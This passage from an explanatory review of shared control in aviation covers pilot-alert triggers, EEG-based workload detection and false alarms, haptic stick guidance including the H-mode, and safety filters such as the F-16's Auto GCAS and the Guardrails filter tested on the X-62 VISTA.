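| Pilot, alerted after 5.5 s | 383 | 6.84 |
| Pilot, alerted immediately | 354 | 6.80 |
| Pilot, alerted by capacity after 1.1 s | 348 | 7.06 |

The capacity alert gave the lowest error and the smoothest handover, but its error was not significantly different from the immediate alert's. Matching the immediate alert would still be useful, because an immediate alert requires detecting the failure the moment it happens. A milder failure, where the trigger took 6.2 seconds, produced a similar pattern of errors, but only three people took that test.

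The autopilot had the most capacity left but the worst tracking error because, as Eraslan and colleagues explain, it wasn't using the actuators effectively to deal with the failure. High remaining capacity can therefore mean that all is well or that the controller is doing too little, and an alarm that responded only to low capacity could miss the second case. The trigger F partly avoids this problem by responding to unusual changes in either direction.

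### A pilot who adjusts the autopilot

In the second arrangement, the adaptive autopilot keeps flying after a failure. The pilot watches the capacity on a screen and moves a lever to set a number, μ, which controls how firmly the autopilot holds back from the actuators' limits. If the autopilot wants a command beyond the edge of the reserve, the actuator receives

u = (u_wanted + μ · u_edge) / (1 + μ).

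Suppose the actuator's limit is 3, the last quarter of its range is the reserve, and the autopilot computes a command of 3.25. The reserve then starts at 2.25. With μ at 0, the command stays at 3.25 and the actuator hits its limit. With μ at 1, the command falls to 2.75, and with μ at 4, it falls to 2.45. A larger reserve makes the aircraft follow its target less closely, and the pilot has to judge how much of that to accept. The pilot can also give the autopilot an estimate of how bad the failure is.

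Ten participants from the earlier experiment tried this with a simulated F-16. One failure reduced the actuators' effectiveness to 20% of normal, and a later one reduced it to 15%. With the participants' settings of μ, the error in following the target altitude rose by 0.005 after the first failure, compared with 0.10 for a similar autopilot with μ fixed at 50. Adding an estimate of the failure's severity reduced the rise to 0.004, though the program, not the participants, supplied that estimate, with a deliberate error.

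This experiment is weaker evidence for the human supervisor than it seems. A sound and a coloured line signalled each failure and its severity, and the researchers had already taught participants which settings worked for single failures. The lever ran from 1 to 20, so participants could not have chosen the fixed setting of 50. A fairer comparison would have used a fixed setting within that range, or a program that looked up a setting from the signalled severity. The experiment shows people can learn to set the lever usefully, but a simple rule might have done as well.

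### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger will sometimes activate when the pilot is coping and fail to activate when the pilot needs help. In Air-Guardian, a lower threshold catches more lapses but also takes control from a pilot who glances at an instrument or checks for other aircraft, while a higher one lets a distracted pilot continue. Yin and colleagues tuned the threshold to balance the pilot's control against overall performance.

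False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the measurement is quite accurate, because pilots are coping most of the time. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* lists earlier systems that classified pilots' mental states from EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded at the scalp. In simulated flight, one system detected workload with 82.6% accuracy in pilots it hadn't trained on. Another distinguished normal, low-workload and high-workload states with 86% average accuracy, and a third reached 75% for four states including fatigue and distraction.

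Suppose a system is right 86% of the time whether or not the pilot is overloaded, and the pilot is overloaded in 2% of readings. In 1,000 readings, it would catch 17 of the 20 overloads. It would also raise 137 false alarms in the other 980 readings, so about eight alarms in nine would be false. With one reading every ten seconds, that is roughly 50 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of them, but would also delay help when the pilot needed it.

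How much false alarms matter depends on what the alarm does. A pilot could tolerate many false alarms if each one dims an unimportant display, but if the alarm takes control from the pilot, as in Air-Guardian, each false alarm interrupts someone who was flying normally.

Physiological signals can be ambiguous. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found both increases and decreases in eye fixations under high workload. Pupils tend to widen under heavy workload and narrow with fatigue, so an exhausted and overloaded pilot might have pupils of ordinary size. Kelley and colleagues found pupil diameter to be particularly sensitive to fatigue. They consider the research ready for more realistic settings, but point out that nobody had yet demonstrated every step from physiological signals to a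 prediction of performance under combinations of workload and fatigue.

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) points out that unsafe assistance can corrupt the measurements a system uses to set its own authority, if those measurements are taken while it is already assisting. For example, if a faulty copilot holds the elevator near its limit, the capacity for manoeuvre falls. A rule that gives the copilot more authority when capacity is low would then make the problem worse. Gaze could create a similar loop. When a guardian takes over without warning, the pilot may look down at the instruments to find out why, and the resulting mismatch keeps the guardian in control.

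### Should the system ask first?

Using brain signals to control cockpit automation is an old idea. The P300 is a brain response to an unexpected event, such as an odd sound among familiar ones, and it tends to weaken when a pilot is busy. According to *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States*, NASA researchers showed that monitoring such responses in real time could guide automation in simulated missions.

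Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is still about measurement. *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses EEG recorded from 22 pilots in real flight with six dry electrodes. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of measuring workload for eventual use in adaptive assistance.

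Other recent systems respond to the pilot's state by changing the information people receive, without changing who controls the aircraft. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) uses physiological signs of workload to adjust the guidance that a language model gives pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) studied decision support driven by an eye tracker in a simulated drone system. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* describes a simulator experiment with 25 pairs of pilots and engineers, in which EEG helped regulate when the engineer spoke to the pilot. A false alarm might delay a message or simplify an instruction, which is much easier to recover from than an unexpected change of control.

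In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), US Army researchers tested what happens when automation takes over part of a pilot's work. They gave 24 Army aviators four tasks to do at once on a desktop computer: tracking a moving target with a joystick, watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. The aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours, making them far more experienced than the people in most shared-control studies.

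The researchers judged that turning noisy physiological signals into automation decisions was not yet feasible, so they triggered automation with a model that estimated workload from the tasks in progress, with scores for 192 combinations. The model also predicted workload five seconds ahead, which was possible because the program had information about what was coming. When workload was too high, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce it the most. It then either took over that task automatically (a forced handoff) or suggested that the pilot hand it over (a voluntary one).

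The aviators understood the situation better (p < 0.001) and trusted the automation more (p = 0.002) after voluntary handoffs than after forced ones. After forced handoffs, they spent more time watching tasks the automation was already doing, so they benefited less from the help. The handoff method did not clearly affect overall workload (p = 0.205), even though answering a suggestion is a small task.

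Displaying the system's state and reasons also had drawbacks, because it increased workload and the aviators anticipated events better without it. MIT News reports feedback that Air-Guardian could use a simple indicator, such as a bar, to show when it takes control. A pilot needs to know who is flying, and a bar is much easier to read than the Army's display, but Vogl and colleagues' results are a reason to keep the indicator simple.

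The researchers recommend voluntary handoffs by default and forced ones only in emergencies. But the tasks in their experiment were separate, and the pilots were alert enough to answer. A badly overloaded pilot may not notice the offer of a handoff, and an unconscious one can't accept it. A system that asks first therefore needs a time limit for the answer, and near the ground a few seconds may be too long.

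## What changes when the pilot feels the controller through the stick?

The controller can offer help by pushing on the stick. A busy pilot can accept by letting the stick move or refuse by holding it still, without having to read and answer a message or look away from the runway.

Researchers call this arrangement, in which only the stick's position commands the aircraft, *haptic shared control* ("haptic" means to do with touch). Holding the stick 5° left always commands 5° left. A residual copilot instead adds its own command to the pilot's without moving the stick. If the pilot holds the stick 5° left and the copilot adds the equivalent of 10° right, the aircraft responds as if the stick were 5° right. To get the turn they asked for, the pilot would have to hold the stick 15° left, and could find that angle only by watching the aircraft.

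Some designs let the pilot feel the controller but still mix the pilot's input with the controller's. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes one for aircraft, the haptic flight director that de Stigter and colleagues at Delft proposed in 2007. When the stick is centred, the aircraft follows the controller alone. The pilot feels the controller's actions as forces that disturb the stick, and any movement away from the centre adds the pilot's input to the controller's. A pilot who agrees with the controller must therefore resist these forces to keep the stick centred, rather than yield to them as in haptic shared control.

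Abbink and colleagues object that the pilot can't tell what such a controller is sending to the aircraft, so it's hard to know when or how to disagree. The aircraft's response to the stick also keeps changing, which could weaken the pilot's sense of how it handles and leave them less prepared if the controller fails. The objection rests on reasoning, because nobody had studied these long-term effects when they wrote.

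### Four principles

From earlier research on automation, Abbink and colleagues draw four principles. The operator should:

1. always remain in control, but be able to feel or start smooth shifts in how much the automation does;
2. receive continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are;
3. interact with the automation continuously; and
4. perform better, work less hard, or both.

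The pilot and controller interact continuously through forces on the stick, so the pilot can always feel which way the controller would move it and how strongly. The pilot learns much less about the controller's limits, because a firm push feels the same whether or not a learned controller's training covered the situation. The pilot remains in control only if the stick's motor is weaker than the pilot's arm.

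Abbink and colleagues found ample evidence, mostly from driving, that guidance people can feel through the controls has short-term benefits. In one study they cite, by Griffiths and Gillespie, guidance through the steering wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. But most studies compared guidance with unaided control, not with full automation, and assumed that the guidance was right. Abbink and colleagues expected that people who feel the controller would keep their skills and catch its errors more easily, but they had no proof of this.

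### How hard the pilot has to push

When the stick is still, the forces on it balance. The stick has a spring that pulls it to the centre, and the guidance acts like a second spring that pulls it to the controller's target. To hold the stick at angle x, the pilot has to supply

F = k_stick · x + k_guide · (x − x_target),

where k_stick and k_guide are the stiffnesses of the two springs, and angles and forces to the right are positive.

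Suppose the stick's own stiffness is 2 newtons (N) per degree and the guidance stiffness is 3 N per degree. The controller's target is +10°, but the pilot wants −5°. To hold the stick at −5°, the pilot has to push left with 2 × 5 = 10 N against the stick's spring and 3 × 15 = 45 N against the guidance. The total is 55 N, about the weight of 5.6 kilograms, compared with 10 N without guidance.

Designers can cap the guidance force. With a 15 N cap, the same override takes 25 N. The table also shows what happens if the controller makes a bad mistake and sets its target at +20°.

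| | Stick position with hands off (target +10°) | Force to hold −5° (target +10°) | Force to hold −5° (target +20°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0° | 10 N | 10 N |
| Guidance without a cap | +6° | 55 N | 85 N |
| Guidance capped at 15 N | +6° | 25 N | 25 N |

With the cap, the pilot never has to hold more than 15 N on top of the stick's own spring to override the controller, however wrong the controller is. This is particularly useful with a learned controller, which may compute an absurd target in an unfamiliar scene.

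But a cap limits what the controller can do alone. A force of 15 N can't hold the stick more than 7.5° from the centre against a spring of 2 N per degree. If the pilot passed out, the controller couldn't hold the stick at its +10° target, even with stiffer guidance. The cap also keeps the pilot from feeling how large a disagreement is once the stick is more than 5° from the target, because the guidance has already reached 15 N and a disagreement of 6° feels the same as one of 25°.

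The force balance is closely related to blending. A push of 10 N to the left would hold an unaided stick at −5°. With uncapped guidance, the same push leaves the stick at +4°, which is a blend of −5° and +10° with

w = k_guide / (k_stick + k_guide) = 0.6.

Unlike with blended signals, the pilot's hand is also at +4°, so the pilot can feel the command the aircraft is receiving and push harder.

Feeling the controller therefore doesn't guarantee that the drone will avoid the tree. If the guidance pushes right and the pilot pushes left only gently, the stick can settle near the middle and the drone hits the trunk. Abbink and colleagues describe a remedy that Della Penna and colleagues tested in a driving simulator. When an obstacle appears, the system stops guiding the driver along a single route and lowers the wheel's stiffness around the steering angle that leads into the obstacle. If the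 situation is urgent enough, the stiffness drops below zero, and the wheel pushes away from that angle on both sides.

For the stick above, a guidance stiffness of −3 N per degree around the centre would leave a total of −1 N per degree. At 4° off centre, the stick would push outwards with 4 N, and a pilot who wanted to fly straight ahead would have to hold it at the centre. The person chooses the side, and the guidance helps them steer that way. Drivers had fewer crashes and used less force with this system than without it.

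### Tuning the force to the arm

The drivers also responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with the guidance. Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers were responding with their muscles and reflexes instead of first interpreting what they saw.

An arm doesn't push with a fixed force. It behaves more like a third spring, and its owner can change the stiffness. People who stay relaxed let the guidance move their hand. People who tense opposing muscles at the same time resist it, and people who actively give way add to it. If the arm pulls towards the pilot's chosen angle with stiffness k_arm, the stick settles at

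x = (k_arm · x_pilot + k_guide · x_target) / (k_arm + k_guide + k_stick).

In the uncapped example, the pilot aims for −5° whether relaxed or tense. A relaxed arm with a stiffness of 1 N per degree leaves the stick at about +4.2°, while a tense arm with 10 N per degree leaves it at −1.3°. A pilot who tenses up therefore takes some authority back from the controller without deciding to. This helps if the pilot has seen something the controller has not detected, but not if the pilot has frozen.

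The same guidance can therefore be too strong for one person and too weak for another, or for the same person a minute later. Abbink and colleagues call the strength of the connection between the controller's input and the person's the *level of haptic authority*. In their experiments, stiffer guidance generally improved performance and reduced effort, but increased workload when the person and the controller disagreed. They found that none of the user studies with fixed authority explained how the designers chose the forces, and most designers seemed to have used trial and error. They recommend measuring the trade-off between performance and effort, or using tested models of how people's arms respond. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, still found guidelines for choosing guidance torques but none for the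 stiffness around the controller's target.

Abbink and colleagues also propose that the guidance should "mirror the human". People stiffen their arms when staying on course matters, so the guidance should stiffen too when a situation becomes critical and the driver hasn't responded adequately. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) instead weakens the guidance when a driver steers against it. The two rules conflict when a person resists the guidance in a dangerous situation, and which is better depends on whether the person or the controller has assessed the danger correctly.

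### Tight and loose reins

A rider can hold a horse's reins tightly to direct it closely, or loosen them to let it pick its own way while still feeling through them what it is doing. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003) proposed this relationship as a model for automated vehicles. NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) then developed it into a working design called the H-mode, which uses a force-feedback sidestick.

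Abbink and colleagues describe a flight-simulator version in which the guidance is stiff in loose-rein mode, so the controller does most of the flying, and softer in tight-rein mode, where the pilot has most of the authority. If the pilot keeps up a firm input in loose rein, the system changes to tight rein. The automation can offer or start the change back to loose rein. With invented stiffnesses of 6 N per degree for loose rein and 1 N per degree for tight rein, the override in the earlier example would take 100 N in loose rein and 25 N in tight rein. The switch makes it easier for the pilot to override the controller, but the pilot has to push hard for a while to trigger it.

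Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues write in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept* that the reins also carry information about the rider. A horse can infer from slack reins that its rider isn't very engaged. Goodrich and colleagues imagine an aircraft that responds to the pilot's engagement in the same way and, if the pilot is incapacitated, declares an emergency and diverts to a suitable airport. But grip would be as ambiguous as the physiological signals in workload research, since a light touch might come from a distracted pilot or a relaxed, attentive one.

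An early study explored what information the stick should convey. Participants used a sidestick to start and stop a simple simulated vehicle, keep a safe distance behind another vehicle, and switch between the two rein modes. Sometimes the participant and the automation had different danger zones, so they had to find a compromise distance through the forces on the stick. In some sessions, a researcher played the automation using a second, linked stick, and the participants knew this.

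The study produced a small set of touch signals. Vibrations indicated danger and the degree of automation, a push moved the stick away from danger, and a double tick signalled a wish to change speed or distance by one step. In interviews, people generally accepted the horse metaphor and understood it intuitively. This was a design exercise with movement in only one dimension, so it shows that people can learn such signals but doesn't establish whether they make flying safer.

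### Twenty-four pilots and a hidden failure

Schutte, Goodrich and Williams tested a related NASA system with pilots (*Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*). The pilot turns the aircraft towards a section of the route and pulls a trigger on the stick, and the automation follows that section. The motor moves the stick as the automation flies, so the pilot can see and feel what the automation is doing. At the end of the section, the automation releases control and the pilot has to steer onto the next one.

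The designers deliberately left out the ability to program a whole route. Schutte and colleagues argue that people monitor automation better if they have something to do at regular intervals. But a pilot might forget the next turn, so the system warns the pilot before the turn.

The 24 participants had between 50 and 300 hours of flying experience. (The paper's abstract calls them instrument-rated, but its description of the participants contradicts this.) They flew a simplified model of a Dash 8, a twin-engined turboprop, on a desktop simulator. Each pilot flew with manual control, a simplified version of the haptic system and full automation, and repeated one of the three, making four flights in total. During the flights, they also added pairs of numbers and watched for dots in the outside view.

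Pilots rated the haptic system as less mentally demanding than manual flying (12.5 compared with 16.6 on a 20-point scale) and as needing less effort (12.5 compared with 15.6). They felt more aware of their progress along the route than with full automation, but an objective test found no significant difference in awareness. For flying without extra tasks, 15 pilots preferred the haptic system, six preferred full automation and three preferred manual control.

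In one flight, the researchers turned the automation off without warning. Pilots took an average of 26.4 seconds to notice with the haptic system and 117 seconds with full automation (p < 0.05). Feeling the controller may have helped pilots catch the failure sooner, but the failure also appeared differently in the two modes. With full automation, the aircraft stayed in a turn and flew in circles. With the haptic system, the pilot had just steered round a corner and the automation didn't take over again when the pilot requested it. Pilots might have noticed the failure just as quickly with a system that had the same trigger but an ordinary, unmoving stick.

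The pilot and the automation took turns, so the haptic system was closer to gating than to two parties pushing on a stick at once. Its automation was conventional and held the aircraft on a line from the route database. The pilots didn't have to deal with a controller that made errors with high confidence. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* describes a broader range of automation in a motion-based simulator, from assisted manual flying to following a stored route and actions that the automation starts itself.

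### Pushing a drone away from obstacles

The guidance in the force-balance example pulls the stick towards a target. Guidance can also push the stick away from danger, with a force that grows as the vehicle approaches a boundary. Abbink and colleagues cite Lam and colleagues' 2009 work on remotely flown drones as an example. For instance, a stick might begin to resist when the drone is 3 metres from a wall and reach its maximum of 15 N at 1 metre. If the force increased linearly, it would be 7.5 N at 2 metres.

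Like Schaff and Walter's residual copilot, this kind of guidance works without knowledge of the pilot's goal. But it doesn't guide the drone to its landing pad, and it pushes against a pilot who wants to fly close to the wall to inspect a crack. The rule that converts distance into force is a conventional one written by a designer.

A force can tell the pilot to move left but not why. Remote operators may need the reason, since they see the surroundings only through a camera. Mbanisi and Gennert (2022), in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, compared forces with pictures for 15 students steering a simulated wheeled robot through a crowded hall. A conventional collision-avoidance program worked out a safe velocity close to the one the operator had commanded, and the stick pushed towards it:

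force = K · (safe velocity − commanded velocity).

The gain, K, has the same role as the guidance stiffness. The operator can easily overrule the force when K is low, but the controller overrides the operator when K is high enough. In some trials, the screen also displayed the suggested path or bars showing how far to steer.

The students preferred having both forces and a drawn path to having either alone, though the combination didn't improve their navigation. The drawn path helped them understand the controller better than the equivalent forces did. Twelve of the 15 had never used a haptic device, so people with more practice might have benefited more from the forces. Mbanisi and Gennert also cite a drone experiment by Ho and colleagues in which people preferred a display that directly matched the forces they felt. A display that explains the forces may therefore be worth adding even when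 pilots fly equally well without it.

### A stick whose centre moves

A designer can move the centre of the stick's own spring instead of adding a second spring. If the spring has a stiffness of 2 N per degree and its centre moves to +10°, the stick will rest at exactly +10° with no hands on it, and the pilot will need 30 N to hold it at −5°.

*Taming the Tilt* (Milz, May and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a simulated electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Its wings and propellers point upwards for hovering and tilt forwards for cruise. In older aircraft that changed from hovering to forward flight, pilots had to coordinate several controls at once, but here a single stick is enough. Pushing it forward commands forward acceleration, and the flight computers tilt the wings.

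The transition lasts from 10 to 37 metres per second. When the aircraft is accelerating, the stick's neutral point (the position it returns to when released) depends on the speed, v:

- just above 10 metres per second, it is (v − 10) / Δ;
- in the middle of the transition, it is 1, which means fully forward;
- just below 37 metres per second, it is (37 − v) / Δ; and
- outside the transition, it is 0, the centre.

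Δ is the width of the speed range over which the neutral point moves. If Δ is 5 metres per second, for example, the neutral point is 40% of the way forward at 12 metres per second and fully forward from 15 to 32. When the aircraft slows down, the neutral point moves backwards. The stick also becomes harder to move away from its neutral point as the transition begins, and this resistance fades as the transition ends.

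Once the pilot starts the transition, the stick stays forward even if the pilot lets go, so the aircraft keeps accelerating to cruise instead of holding its current speed. That suits a pilot who wants to cruise, but not one who let go because something seemed wrong.

The stick's sideways resistance increases with the bank angle until it reaches a maximum at a set limit. This is a simple form of haptic *envelope protection*, which uses force to discourage a pilot from flying towards the edge of the aircraft's safe range. The software separately limits the pilot's commands, even if the pilot ignores the force.

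Milz and colleagues tested the system in a cockpit mounted on an industrial robot arm, which moved the cockpit to imitate flight. They reported only qualitative results. Non-experts adapted quickly, while conventionally trained pilots needed more time to get used to the controls. The simulation did not include wind, turbulence or failures.

The numbers come from an optimisation program that flew the mission without a person. It minimised a score that combined mission time with the squared distance of the stick from its neutral point, added up over the flight. Moving the neutral point reduced the score from 281.8 to 261.7. The mission took 127 seconds in both cases, so the stick-input part of the score fell by about 13%. But some of that reduction follows from the definition, because a stick that the motor holds fully forward counts as no input. The score also leaves out the stick's extra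 resistance, so it doesn't measure how hard a pilot would have to work. Both the formulas for the stick's forces and the control laws behind them are hand-written.

### When a learned policy sets the target

A learned controller could drive any of these sticks with little change to the force system. Abbink and colleagues divide haptic guidance into two steps. The first works out the best stick position for the situation, and the second turns that position into a force. A learned policy can do the first step, while an ordinary spring law with a cap on the force does the second.

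Moon and Seo (2021), in *Optimal Action-based or User Prediction-based Haptic Guidance*, built such a system for a video game of air hockey. Players moved a handle to position their paddle, and a motor pushed the handle towards a target that a neural network had chosen. Moon and Seo compared two kinds of target:

- The *optimal action* is the best move according to a network that learned by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself.
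- The *predicted action* is the move this player is about to make, according to a network trained on nine other people's games and then adjusted after one game with the new player.

The force followed the spring law, up to a safety cap. Each network also estimated the uncertainty of its output, and the system reduced the force as this uncertainty increased, removing it above a threshold. Without this adjustment, a push would feel equally firm however uncertain the output was. But the uncertainty estimate also comes from a trained network, so it too may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

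In a third version, the system averaged the forces towards the two targets and multiplied the result by

cos²(φ/2),

where φ is the angle between them. The multiplier is 1 when the forces point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposed. At the tree, if the best route were to the right and the pilot were about to go left, the guidance would largely disappear and leave the choice to the pilot.

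Twenty people aged 21 to 30 played with each type of guidance. They won a larger share of rounds with all three types than without guidance, with no significant difference between the three. Players found guidance towards the predicted action more natural, comfortable and controllable than guidance towards the optimal action, and rated the combination about as highly. Playing without guidance still scored highest for naturalness and control.

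If a pilot is about to descend onto the wrong platform, guidance towards an accurately predicted action will help them do it. Guidance towards the optimal action might resist the descent, but only if the controller has correctly inferred which platform the pilot means to reach.

The combined guidance also produced the least disagreement between the force and the player's movements. However, Moon and Seo's measure of disagreement is proportional to the force, so halving the force halves the score even if the player moves the same way. Both the uncertainty rule and the combination rule weaken the force, so some of the improvement comes from how the measure is defined. The interviews are better evidence for the uncertainty rule. Five players complained that the optimal-action guidance interfered too much without the rule, and two complained with it.

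Moon and Seo also cite earlier learned guidance for steering tasks, including one system that learned from an expert's movements. The NASA, DLR and Delft systems all used conventional control laws, so their results can't show whether pilots would notice a learned policy's mistakes through the stick. In NASA's test, the automation failed by switching off, but a learned policy that fails may keep pushing just as firmly towards the wrong place.

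## When should a safety system refuse part of a pilot's command?

Force on the stick can discourage a dangerous command, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can still give it. A *safety filter* is a program that checks the command on its way to the aircraft and changes it if necessary. The filter can replace the whole command or apply a partial veto, which removes only the dangerous part.

### The closest command that leaves a way out

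A *minimum-change filter* works out how much to remove. At every step, it solves this problem:

choose the u closest to u_pilot, such that the aircraft can still stay safe after executing u

An aircraft can be safe now and still have no way to stay safe. Suppose an aircraft is 90 metres above its minimum height. It isn't in danger yet, but if it is descending too fast to stop within 90 metres, nothing the pilot does next will help. With d metres to spare and an available deceleration of a, the fastest descent that still leaves room to stop is

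v_max = √(2 · a · d).

If a is 5 m/s² and d is 90 metres, the limit is √900, or 30 metres per second. When the pilot commands a left turn and a descent at 40 metres per second, the filter leaves the turn unchanged and slows the descent to 30 metres per second.

The limit on descent speed tightens as the aircraft gets lower, from 20 metres per second at 40 metres above the minimum height to 10 at 10 metres above it. A pilot who holds the stick forward all the way down therefore comes gradually to a stop at the minimum height. A pilot who descends at 15 metres per second notices nothing until the aircraft is 22.5 metres above the minimum height.

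Broad's filter either passed or blocked each input, so it could not have reduced the descent like this. Neither the minimum-change filter nor Schaff and Walter's residual copilot requires information about the pilot's goal, but the filter checks every command, while the copilot is designed to be safe on average.

The designer still has to decide what "closest" means. In a steep turn, less of the wings' lift points upwards, which can reduce the deceleration available to stop a descent. If that deceleration falls to 3.2 m/s², the descent limit with 90 metres to spare is 24 m/s. The filter could keep the turn and cut the descent to 24 m/s, or level the wings and allow 30 m/s. Which command is closer to the pilot's depends on how the designer weighs a lost turn against a slower descent.

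### A last-moment pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s is the best-known safety system of this kind in service. It replaces the pilot's whole command for a few seconds, so it is an example of gating rather than a partial veto.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. One such crash in 2001 killed a test pilot and a photographer, whose jet didn't have Auto GCAS. The commander of the pilot's former squadron said the system could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

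FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the introduction to an open-source version for other aircraft, describes two main parts. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. If a collision is about to happen, a controller rolls the wings level and pulls up. The design has three priorities, in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
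3. Avoid ground collisions.

Avoiding collisions comes last because the system could itself cause an accident. For example, it switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, since pulling up in an inverted aircraft would send it into the ground. The second priority is to protect the pilot's work. Unnecessary activations, called nuisance fly-ups, can distract or disorient pilots, and pilots who get too many turn the system off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. It discusses working out what counts as a nuisance by using a recovery system that the pilot activates.

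To interfere as little as possible, the system waits until the last moment. With simplified, invented numbers, suppose a banked jet is diving at 30° and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Rolling level takes a second and costs 100 metres. Pulling up at 40 m/s² (about 5 g in total) then bends the path into a circle with a radius of 200² / 40, or 1,000 metres, and levelling out costs another

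1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres.

With a margin of 50 metres, the recovery has to begin at 284 metres. A pilot who always starts to recover at 300 metres would never notice the system. With a margin of 150 metres, the recovery would begin at 384 metres and interrupt that pilot on every dive.

Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system. A conscious pilot can therefore refuse a mistaken fly-up, and the system can still help an unconscious pilot, who needs it most. A disoriented pilot is the difficult case, because they may be awake and sure that a needed fly-up is wrong.

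### Saves and nuisance fly-ups

According to Air Combat Command, the development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those fly-ups were representative of service, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, and claims it can prevent 98% of these crashes. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no such accident in more than eight years.

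These counts don't show how often the system pulled up when the pilot would have recovered anyway, so they can't establish how well it meets its second priority. Pilots' attitudes give some indirect evidence. Slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, describe how pilots fiercely resisted a system that had been in development since at least 1983, even though it might save lives. The developers built trust partly by interviewing and surveying pilots and repeatedly revising the design. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended on a nuisance-free algorithm, fly-ups that resembled what a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

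The system is now spreading to other aircraft. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a version tested on drones and on a Cirrus SR22, a small propeller aircraft. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024) gives a roadmap for certifying the system on small civil aircraft. Such aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so the open-source version chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

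Auto GCAS's record supports the order of its priorities and the use of a late trigger, but it isn't evidence for a learned safety filter. Auto GCAS uses a terrain map, a prediction of the aircraft's path and a fixed manoeuvre, all of which engineers can inspect and test separately. "Do no harm" also requires a system to recognise when it can't be trusted. Auto GCAS can do this by checking its sensors, but a neural network has no equally reliable way to detect an unfamiliar situation.

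### Blending with an escape turn

Auto GCAS would be a poor way to keep an aircraft just inside a boundary, because each activation forces it off its path. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a gentler filter, called Guardrails, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In September 2024, they tested it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

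Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position. In these tests, it was a level turn through 180 degrees. The program records the smallest safety margin, h, along the simulated turn and uses it to set the controller share:

u = (1 − w) · u_pilot + w · u_backup, with w = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup manoeuvre begins to have a noticeable effect. With β at 0.05 per metre, w is 0.007 when the smallest margin is 100 metres, 0.37 when it is 20 metres and 1 when it is zero. The pilot's influence decreases as the aircraft runs out of room for the backup turn, and increases again when the pilot steers away.

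This is a blend, but w depends on the remaining room instead of confidence in a goal. In the tree example, where ordinary blending caused trouble, the backup manoeuvre would have full control by the time the drone had barely enough room to escape. Before then, opposing turns could still cancel out and leave the drone flying straight ahead.

Singletary and colleagues chose blending because it needs much less computation than solving for the closest safe command. However, blending can change more of the command than necessary. Suppose the pilot in the first example commands the left turn and the 40 metres per second descent, and the backup manoeuvre is straight and level. Reducing the descent to 30 metres per second requires a w of 0.25, which also removes a quarter of the turn.

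The tests covered 14 sets of conditions in five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and w never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a *geofence* (a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross), but Guardrails kept the jet flying alongside it. An earlier version stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a geofence.

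The clearest partial veto came in a test that combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a 4 g limit. As the jet reached the floor, the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Guardrails let the aircraft climb but limited the commanded pull to 4 g.

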